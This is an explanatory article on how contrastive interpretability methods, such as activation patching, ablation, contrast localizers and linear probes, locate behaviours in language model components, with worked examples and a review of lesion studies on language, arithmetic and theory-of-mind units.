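# How reliable are contrastive methods for locating behaviours in the components of language models?

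## What does it mean to locate a behaviour in a component?

Contrastive localization is a family of methods for finding which parts of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. The researcher picks two conditions that differ in that behaviour, compares what happens inside the model under each, and attributes the difference to particular components. The conditions may be two sets of sentences, two runs of the model, or the model with and without one of its parts. A component may be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a weight, or a direction learned by a separate algorithm.

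The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training sets the billions of weights in a language model automatically, so a finished model comes with no description of what each component does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that much of this work is motivated by the hope that knowing how a model works will make its critical behaviours easier to detect and control. For example, if a model's refusal of dangerous requests depended on a dozen attention heads, developers could monitor those heads or protect them during later training. Whether that follows depends on what "depended on" means, because researchers use the phrase for several different findings.

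### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers, as its starting representation. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from them and adds the result back on:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

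Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes to it by addition.

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A head scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, takes a weighted mix of information from those tokens, and adds the mix to the current token's stream. Some of the head's weights determine which tokens get a high score, or where the head "attends", and others determine what it copies from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Each neuron in these layers computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

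After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component that added to the stream at that position, as long as the rescaling step just before the output is held fixed. This is the main reason why assigning credit to individual components looks feasible.

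The analyst chooses what counts as a component. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual candidates, which include the residual stream, attention heads, MLP layers, single neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that represents activations as a few active features. Researchers turned to such dictionaries because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take part in several unrelated functions. Studies that borrow from brain imaging instead use "units", which are single values in the residual stream after each layer. An 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer has 131,072 units.

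### A running example: Mary and John

Most of the methods are easiest to understand through one small task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

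The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Subtracting cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general tendency to predict a name at that point. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

To localize the behaviour, one also needs something to compare the sentence with. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) change one word to get "When Mary and John went to the store, *Mary* gave a drink to", which makes the answer "John". The original is the clean prompt, the altered one is the corrupted prompt, and together they form a contrast pair. The two prompts have the same grammar, length, topic and pair of names, and differ only in which name is repeated.

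Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads are mainly responsible for this behaviour. "Duplicate token heads" signal that John has occurred before, "S-inhibition heads" steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Three of the other four classes play supporting roles, and the fourth makes the right answer less likely. A set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

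### What each method compares

A contrast localizer compares responses to two sets of stimuli. Neuroscientists use this method to find language areas in the brain, and AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They fed each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. For each unit, they computed a t-statistic, which measures the difference between its average activations on the two sets relative to how much the activations vary, and kept the units with the highest values. In the Mary and John example, the two sets might be sentences that repeat a name and sentences with three different names. The localizer would select units that respond to the repetition, whether or not they contribute to choosing "Mary".

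A probe compares two labelled classes. The researcher records a component's activations on many sentences, labels each sentence (for example, by whether the indirect object is named first or second), and trains a small classifier to recover the label from the activations. High accuracy on new sentences means that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can read. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a warning that complex probes may infer features that the network itself does not use.

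Ablation compares the model with and without a component. Because a component always outputs something, the researcher has to decide what to replace that output with, and there are three common choices.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary task sentences would have left one useful fact in place, namely that some name occurs twice.
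- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component had on a different input. Any one replacement can be a fluke, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on another prompt while replacing one component's activation with its saved value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run and checks whether this restores the right answer. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run and checks whether this removes the right answer. Noising is therefore a resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement.

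Zhang and Nanda put the result of denoising on a scale:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. Suppose the clean prompt gives +3.5 and the corrupted prompt −3.5. If patching one head into the corrupted run lifts the score to 0, the effect is 3.5 / 7, or 0.5, and the head has restored half of the behaviour. To cover a whole model the researcher repeats this for every head or layer. That gets expensive, and attribution patching offers a shortcut by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

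### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output directly, by writing to it, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. McGrath and colleagues describe these effects with terms from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when later components can change in response. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep the values they had in the run without the ablation.

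In a hypothetical model, the logit difference is the sum of what head A, a later head B, and everything else write to the output. Head B takes part of its input from head A.

| Situation | Head A | Head B | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| A set to zero, B held at its old value | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A set to zero, B free to react | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

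The direct effect of removing A is a drop of 2. The total effect is a drop of 3, because B contributes less without A's input. The extra 1 is the indirect effect. If B's contribution had instead risen to 3.0, partly compensating for the loss of A (self-repair), the total effect would have been a drop of only 0.5, but the direct effect would still have been a drop of 2.

An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. To get the direct effect, one can multiply the component's output by the model's output matrix and look at the resulting logits. Wang and colleagues used a third technique, path patching, which lets a replaced value affect the model only through chosen connections. When they confined the change to the direct routes from each head to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching the three name movers, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer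 and head, sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching two others, 10.7 and 11.10, *raised* it, so in the intact model they work against the right answer.

A ranking by direct effect would miss the duplicate token heads, even though the circuit depends on them. They operate at the second "John", several tokens before the end of the prompt, and nothing written at that position reaches the final prediction unless a later attention head carries it there. Their direct effect is therefore zero by construction.

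### Three claims behind "located here"

The sentence "the behaviour is located in these components" can stand for three claims.

Representational localization means that a researcher can read the relevant information from a particular set of components. Probes and contrast localizers give evidence for this. The claim is modest, because the same information may be just as readable from many other components. To show that the information is concentrated in this set, a researcher would have to compare it with other sets of the same size.

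Causal localization means that intervening on these components changes the behaviour. This takes ablation or patching.

Editable localization means that changing the weights of these components produces a lasting change in the behaviour, ideally with little effect on anything else. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability usually needs this third claim. It also needs its own evidence. A successful edit shows that these weights can alter the behaviour, but the model may have computed it elsewhere before the edit.

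Researchers can easily collect evidence for one claim and state another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with refusal. If the activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that supports a causal claim for the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the refusal.

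### Necessity and sufficiency

Causal claims also come in two kinds, necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates. Noising tests for necessity and denoising tests for sufficiency, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric.

They illustrate this with a toy circuit in which component C combines the outputs of A and B. If C needs both inputs (an AND gate), corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three components. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. If C needs only one input (an OR gate), restoring either A or B is enough, so denoising finds all three. Noising A alone then has no effect, because B still supplies the input C needs. A researcher who patches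 in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit, and cannot tell beforehand which direction will miss it.

The word "sufficient" can also mislead. In another of their toy examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early head, which carries "Nobel" forward, and a later neuron, which combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, but the restored value comes from a clean run and already includes the head's contribution. The result therefore shows only that the neuron's *output* is enough. A stricter test measures the proposed circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is kept intact and everything outside it is replaced.

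Barez and colleagues score both necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the component is removed, and sufficiency is the share that remains when only the component is active. In the invented model above, removing head A reduces the logit difference from 4 to 1, so its necessity is 0.75. Zeroing everything except head A leaves a logit difference of 2, so its sufficiency is 0.5. The two scores add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a single total, and a necessity of 0.75 does not mean that head A produces 75% of the logit difference. In practice, according to the same survey, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

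We can know that a component is necessary for a behaviour without knowing what it contributes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a harder test to claims about the roles of attention heads. The test moves an activation from one prompt into a matched prompt that calls for a different computation, then checks whether the answer shifts towards the first prompt's computation by more than it does in controls.

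The table lists what each method measures and the most that a positive result supports by itself.

| Method | Quantity measured | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast localizer | Difference in a unit's activation between two sets of stimuli | Representational: the unit responds differently to the two sets |
| Probe | Accuracy in predicting a label from activations | Representational: the property is readable here |
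| Ablation | Total effect of removing the component | Causal: necessary, given this replacement value |
| Patching, corrupted value into clean run | Drop in logit difference | Causal: necessary for what separates the two prompts |
| Patching, clean value into corrupted run | Share of logit difference restored | Causal: this output is enough to restore the answer |
| Attribution patching | Gradient estimate of a patching effect | None until actual patching confirms it |
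| Weight edit confined to the component | Change in the target behaviour and in unrelated ones | Editable: the behaviour can be changed here |

### Located relative to what?

Every entry in the last column depends on the choice of units, budget (how many units the researcher may select), dataset and measure.

The IOI circuit shows how much the first two matter. Its 26 heads are 18% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, which is not very compact. The circuit is only 1.1% of the total if each head is counted separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues do because most heads in the circuit matter only at particular positions. With a contrast localizer, the researcher sets the budget as a cut-off. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects the top 1% of units and repeats its key analyses at 0.5% and 5% to see whether the findings hold. *Causal Syntax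 Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026), which studies models that write program code, adds another safeguard by checking each localization claim against random sets of components of the same size. Without that comparison, one cannot know whether any set of that size would have done as well.

A contrastive dataset can only reveal components that deal with the difference between its paired prompts, so it misses components that treat both prompts alike, however essential they are. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian highlights the components that handle the language of the prompt, while patching from "The Louvre is in" highlights those that handle the landmark and the recall of its location. On the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda found that different ways of corrupting the prompt picked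 out different sets of heads.

The result can also depend on how the effect is measured. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. But this difference also rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

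## Do the units that respond most to a contrast cause the behaviour?

The units that a contrast localizer selects may not cause a behaviour, so researchers test them by removing them and checking how the model's behaviour changes. The results so far depend heavily on the contrast. When researchers remove the units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words, language models stop producing sensible text. But removing units selected for hard arithmetic, or for reasoning about other people's beliefs, often does no more damage than removing other units.

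### From brain scans to language models

The method comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across a person's brain. To find someone's language areas, neuroscientists scan them while they read sentences and lists of non-words, and mark the regions that respond more to the sentences. It is much harder to show that language depends on those regions. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that researchers who study people have to rely on cases of brain damage or on coarse magnetic stimulation. In a language model, researchers can switch off any unit.

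The procedure for language models has six steps.

1. Assemble a target set of stimuli that calls on the ability, and a control set that is as similar as possible but doesn't.
2. Run every stimulus through the model and record each unit's value. A stimulus has many tokens, so take the value at the last token or the average over all of them.
3. For each unit, compute Welch's t, a version of the t-statistic that allows the two sets to vary by different amounts: t = (target mean − control mean) / √(target variance / number of target stimuli + control variance / number of control stimuli).
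4. Rank the units by t and keep the top share, often 1%.
5. Set those units to zero, which these studies call a lesion, and run the model on a benchmark.
6. Do the same with an equal number of control units, and compare the losses.

Step 6 matters because lesioning units can impair the model whatever their role. Activations are rarely exactly zero, as Hanna and colleagues note, so zeroing them can put the model in a state it never enters in normal use.

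Steps 1 to 4 don't measure a unit's effect on the output. A unit gets a high t if its average activation differs a lot between the sets, or differs slightly but very consistently, whether or not later layers use the difference.

Research on image classifiers had already raised doubts about the link between response and importance. Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by its class selectivity:

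selectivity = (average for its top class − average for the other classes) / (sum of these two averages)

A unit that is active only for pictures of beds has a selectivity score of 1, and a unit that is equally active for everything scores 0. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), ablation showed little relationship between this score and a unit's importance for overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because highly selective units are crucial for recognizing particular classes. But selectivity was only weakly correlated with importance for a particular class, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

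However, these experiments mostly removed one unit at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that removing many units together had suggested that selectivity helps, possibly because other units can compensate for the loss of a single one. Contrast localizers remove hundreds or thousands of units at once, so the older results don't establish whether the units they select cause the behaviour.

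### How a confound selects the wrong unit

A confound is any difference between the two sets other than the one the researcher cares about. The t-statistic reflects both kinds of difference.

Suppose we compare hard sums with easy ones to find units that handle carrying in addition. Suppose also that one unit responds to the length of the numbers and another responds when a sum requires carrying.

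| Sum | Set | Carrying? | Length unit | Carrying unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 + 168 | Hard | Yes | 5 | 6 |
| 112 + 105 | Hard | No | 5 | 1 |
| 156 + 187 | Hard | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| 121 + 134 | Hard | No | 6 | 1 |
| 8 + 7 | Easy | Yes | 1 | 6 |
| 3 + 4 | Easy | No | 1 | 1 |
| 12 + 5 | Easy | No | 2 | 1 |
| 11 + 14 | Easy | No | 2 | 1 |

The length unit averages 5.5 on the hard sums and 1.5 on the easy ones, which gives t = 9.8. The carrying unit averages 3.5 and 2.25, but it varies a lot within each set, so its t is only 0.65. The localizer therefore selects the length unit, although we were looking for the carrying unit. More sums of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A better contrast compares the two hard sums that need carrying with the two that don't. The length unit averages 5.5 in both groups, so the localizer no longer selects it, while the carrying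 unit averages 6 in the first group and 1 in the second.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' arithmetic localizer compares hard problems, which use numbers from 100 to 200, with easy problems, which use numbers from 1 to 20. A unit that simply responds to larger numbers could therefore score well. Their localizer for theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others believe or want) has a different weakness. Its target stories describe a person with a false belief, and its control stories describe a photograph, map or sign that is out of date. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* that the control stories involve no human agents. A unit that simply responds to people could therefore score well.

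One way to check for such confounds is to change the form of the stimuli while keeping their content. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* with neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of a range. They presented each number as digits ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"). A neuron that tracks quantity should respond similarly to both. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation between the two response curves was 0.59 to 0.70, but this is less impressive given that random neurons reached 0.30 to 0.51.

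### What breaks when the units are gone

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the sentence localizer on 18 models and lesioned ten of them, none larger than 13 billion parameters. They measured the damage on two grammar benchmarks, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader test of language understanding. They used ten instruction-tuned models for reasoning and social tasks, using multiple-choice questions from MATH (mathematics problems) and ToMi (stories about where someone will look for an object).

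In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied the method to grammar alone, in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 syntactic phenomena. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For each phenomenon, they selected units using half of the pairs, then lesioned those units and tested the model on the other half.

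The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points. The figures for AlKhamissi and colleagues are averages of their per-model scores.

| Contrast and benchmark | Units removed | Loss, selected units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences v non-words, three language benchmarks | 0.125% | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Sentences v non-words, three language benchmarks | 1% | 28.5 | 2.4 |
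| Grammatical v ungrammatical, BLiMP | 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Grammatical v ungrammatical, BLiMP | 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Grammatical v ungrammatical, BLiMP | 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| Hard v easy arithmetic, MATH | 1% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| False-belief v false-photograph stories, ToMi | 1% | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The language result is hard to dismiss. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing the selected 0.125% of units had an effect size (Cohen's d, a difference measured in standard deviations) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Removing 46 units from Gemma-2B cut its average score from 69.7 to 45.4. The effect was smaller in other models, such as LLaMA-3.1-8B, which lost less than 2 points when 163 units were removed and fell to 55.9 only when 1,310 were. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" after the selected units were removed, but completed the sentence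 as usual after random units were removed.

The units' responses are consistent with calling them language units. As in the brain's language areas, they responded most to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between. They also responded less to equations and program code than to sentences. The lesions are weaker evidence. People with damage to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other minds, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their lesioned models couldn't do any task set in words. So the units could be specific to language, or every computation in the model could rely on them.

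One worry is that some units in a transformer are outliers, with values far larger than the rest. Zeroing one of these disturbs the model much more than zeroing a typical unit, and a random 1% will contain few of them. The random draws in this study do not match the selected units in size of activation, as a fairer control group would.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues addressed part of this worry by testing whether the localizer picks the same outliers whatever the stimuli. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer on two separate batches. The two selections overlapped by 1.03%, about the level expected by chance. For the real phenomena, the overlap between halves of the data ranged from 63% to 95%.

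These units respond very reliably to particular grammatical contrasts, but that reliability did not predict how much damage removing them would do. Across the 67 phenomena, the correlation between the two was 0.164 and not significant (p = 0.184). The damage also varied greatly by model, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, which is less than the average loss from removing random units. Removing the selected 1% of units did 5.9 points more damage than removing a random 1%, but at 5% the gap was only 2.5 points, presumably because removing that many units of any kind does general damage.

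When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the units' values with an average instead of zero, the losses were 7.9 points for selected units and 5.8 for random ones. This check is weaker than it sounds, because they describe the average as a mean over all units in all layers, and in most of their models that mean is very close to zero.

They also used the localizer to find which phenomena share units. Different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with each other and 6% to 8% with phenomena outside agreement. To test whether these units respond to any odd change in a sentence, the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, leaving the grammar intact. Units selected for the swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, which is a little lower than the overlap among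 kinds of agreement but far above the 1% expected by chance. Some of the agreement units are therefore probably responding to something less specific than agreement.

For mathematics and theory of mind, the averages obscure large differences between models. AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialized units for reasoning in three models and for social inference in four. Phi-3.5-Mini is one of their better cases on MATH. Its score fell from 40.3 to 32.1 without the selected units and rose to 41.6 without randomly chosen units. Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 48.8 to between 39 and 40 whichever set was removed. On ToMi, Qwen2.5-3B lost 4 points without its theory-of-mind units and 17 without random ones.

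Some of these scores are also poor measures of ability. MATH has four options per question, so Falcon-7B's starting score of 24.8 is about what guessing would give, which leaves no ability for a lesion to remove. On ToMi, both kinds of lesion lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on false-belief questions from 50.7 to 17.8 but raised its accuracy on true-belief questions from 86.4 to over 96. That looks more like a shift towards one type of answer than a loss of social ability. On false-belief questions alone, lesioning the selected units did lower accuracy somewhat more across the ten models, by an average of 10.8 points against 7.9 for the other kind of lesion.

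### The test by Jamaa and colleagues

Jamaa and colleagues, a group that includes two of the four researchers behind the original study, then tested the reasoning and social localizers on a larger scale. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. The stimuli were the same: 10 false-belief stories against 10 false-photograph stories, and 100 hard arithmetic problems against 100 easy ones. They averaged each unit's activation over all tokens and lesioned 1% of units in each of three conditions:

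- Top: the units with the highest t-values.
- Bottom: the units with the lowest t-values.
- Random: units drawn from the whole model, with 15 separate draws per model.

For theory of mind, they used false-belief questions from three benchmarks: ToMi (short stories), OpenToM (more elaborate stories) and FanToM (conversations that characters join and leave). For mathematics, they used MATH, plus MathVista and MMStar for the vision-language models.

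Removing the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop in score than the control conditions on any benchmark. On MATH, removing the bottom units lowered the score significantly more than removing either the top units or random ones. Removing the arithmetic units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

The tests used 11 models per text benchmark and only 5 per image benchmark, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists. The MATH and cross-task results are more troubling because both are the opposite of what the method predicts.

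### What could explain the failure?

Jamaa and colleagues describe the "bottom" units as the least activated and treat them as a control. But the formula in their appendix gives a signed t-value, so a unit that responds equally to both sets has a t near zero and lands in the middle of the ranking. The lowest values belong to units that respond much more to the control set. In the arithmetic contrast, those units have higher activations for problems like 7 + 12 than for problems like 137 + 168. They may well take part in arithmetic, which could explain why removing them hurts performance.

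Values in the residual stream can be negative, and the formula doesn't take absolute values. A unit that goes from −1 on easy problems to −5 on hard ones therefore ranks at the bottom, even though it reacts strongly to the hard ones. This makes the surprising damage from bottom units weaker evidence against localizers than it first appears, but it doesn't explain why the top units also failed to beat the random ones. Kryvosheieva and colleagues avoid the sign problem by taking absolute values before they compute t.

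Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimulus sets were too narrow. This is plausible for theory of mind. Suppose a model has 131,072 units, none of which truly distinguishes the two kinds of story. With ten stories of each kind, about 1,310 units would still have a t above 2.55 by chance, enough to fill a selection of the top 1%. With ten times as many stories, a unit that does distinguish them would have an expected t about three times as large, so it would be easier to tell from chance. Selecting units on small samples also exaggerates how selective they are. In one model, Wu and colleagues found that the most selective neurons separated a concept from other material by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to select them, but by about 2 on new data.

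Too few stimuli can't be the only explanation, though, because the arithmetic localizer had 100 problems on each side and still did worst on MATH. Its problems were narrow in content, covering only addition and subtraction, while MATH includes geometry, algebra and probability.

The scoring also differed. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the candidate answers, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had the model generate the letter of its choice. A lesion can ruin a model's ability to answer with a letter while leaving its reasoning intact. The scores could therefore include damage unrelated to mathematics or beliefs, which would make the difference between conditions harder to see. But the same scoring applied to the top, bottom and random lesions, so it can't by itself explain why one lesion did more harm than another.

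The choice of units is another possible explanation. Each unit is a single value in the output of a transformer block, which mixes the contributions of every earlier layer. If a model represents beliefs as directions across many values, any single value might not stand out. Jamaa and colleagues suggest looking at activations inside the blocks instead. But the language localizer succeeded with the same kind of unit, so this choice can only be part of the explanation.

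Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, fixed two of these problems. They wrote 1,400 theory-of-mind stimuli with the help of GPT-5 and tested 20 models. They used the units with t-values closest to zero as controls, and these really are unresponsive to the contrast. However, they selected target units by the absolute size of t, so a unit that responds much more strongly to the control stories than to the theory-of-mind stories could count as part of the theory-of-mind network. Jamaa and colleagues would have put the same unit in the bottom group.

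With these changes, removing the selected units reduced performance slightly more than removing the control units did. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, removing the selected units reduced theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 compared with the intact language model. That was 0.06 more than the reduction from removing control units (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11). Removing the control units, which didn't respond to the contrast at all, therefore did about three-quarters as much harm.

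The excess came from three of the eight localizers. One of the three used the most closely matched contrast, in which the target and control items share a story and differ only in the question. In one story, a glitch turns Nora's fair offer to Ben into an offer of 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money Ben will have. This design avoids the confound of comparing stories about people with stories about photographs. But removing the units selected by this localizer also lowered performance on general language benchmarks. For the localizers that Tsvilodub and colleagues examined most closely, removing the units impaired entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where) about as much as theory of mind, so the units may serve a skill that false-belief stories also require.

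### Why language is the easier case

The sentence localizer compares ordinary text with gibberish. Almost everything a model has learned to do with text, such as recognizing words, building phrases and predicting what comes next, helps with ordinary text but hardly at all with gibberish. The contrast therefore has many confounds, but they hardly matter for the lesion test. The benchmarks need all of those abilities too, so removing the selected units will lower the score whichever ability they support.

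A reasoning contrast compares two sets of fluent text. To answer a question about an outdated photograph, a model has to read the story, keep track of what changed, and separate the present state of the world from an old record of it. A false-belief question requires most of the same steps. Similarly, easy sums need addition as much as hard ones do. Units that do this shared work respond alike to both sets and get a low t, however essential they are. The contrast instead picks out units that respond to the small part of the computation that differs, or to surface features such as the length of the numbers or the presence of people.

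Many behaviours that matter for safety are closer to the second case. A request that a model refuses and a similar one that it answers are both fluent English, and they may differ in topic, tone and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses. Even if a localizer works when it contrasts sentences with non-words, there is little reason to trust the units it selects for these behaviours without a lesion test against well-matched controls.

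## If a probe can read something from a component, does the model use it?

A probe shows that a component's activations contain information about a property, but later layers may not use that information. Researchers who probed and intervened on the same model have found places where a probe scores 100% but an intervention changes nothing. They have also found directions that strongly affect the output even though a probe can read little from them. In other models, probing and intervention results roughly agree.

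### How probes produce a map

A contrast localizer scores one unit at a time, so it can miss information that is spread thinly over many units. A linear probe avoids this by combining all the values in an activation. To find where GPT-2 small represents the order of the names in the Mary and John task, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Run the model on 2,000 sentences and save the vector h that one layer produces at the last token of each. Label a sentence 1 if the indirect object comes first and 0 if it comes second.
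2. Train the probe on 1,500 of these vectors. It computes p = σ(w·h + b), where w has one weight for each value in h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to the labels. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Test the probe on the other 500 vectors. It gets a sentence right if p is on the correct side of 0.5, and guessing would give 50%.
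4. Repeat with a new probe for every layer, or for the output of every head.

A plot of the accuracies by depth appears to show where the model stores the order of the names. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) calls probing across depths a sweep, and notes that researchers often also train a separate probe for every token position.

A probe is most accurate where a property is easiest to read, which may not be where the model computes or uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-2-9B for whether it was about to answer "True" or "False". Accuracy rose from chance in the early layers to a plateau around layer 20. But layers add to the residual stream, so whatever layer 15 writes can stay readable in layer 25 even if nothing uses it. The probe may also be reading a confound. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which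 can be a confound when probing for part of speech.

### A network that ignores what a probe can read

Suppose a tiny network computes whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Its inputs are s, which is 1 for a plural subject, and t, which is 1 for a past-tense verb. It has two neurons, h₁ = s + t and h₂ = s − t, and its output is h₁ + h₂.

| Sentence | s | t | h₁ | h₂ | Output (h₁ + h₂) | Probe for tense (h₁ − h₂) |
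|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog ran | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| The dogs run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The dogs ran | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The probe identifies the tense perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on tense because the two neurons' tense terms cancel. The output weights point along (1, 1), and the probe's weights point along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). Adding any amount to h₁ and subtracting the same amount from h₂ therefore leaves the output unchanged.

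Ablating a neuron would be misleading here. With h₁ set to zero, the output becomes s − t, which differs from the original output for three of the four sentences. The output now depends on tense, but only because of the ablation. A researcher who knew that the layer contains tense, and saw that removing part of the layer breaks the network, could wrongly conclude that the network uses tense. To test whether the network uses a property, the intervention has to change that property without changing anything else in the layer.

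### Three older remedies

Early work on probes had a different worry, which was that a probe might learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "dog", for example, always had the same meaningless tag. A probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them. They then defined

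selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes' accuracy on real tags differed by just 0.1 points, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference in selectivity.

The control also changed which layer looked best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorize.

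Researchers still use such controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, the baseline, on a parity task (whether a count is odd or even), while the real probes reached nearly 100%. But low selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode the answers to a random task. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations often preserve the word's identity.

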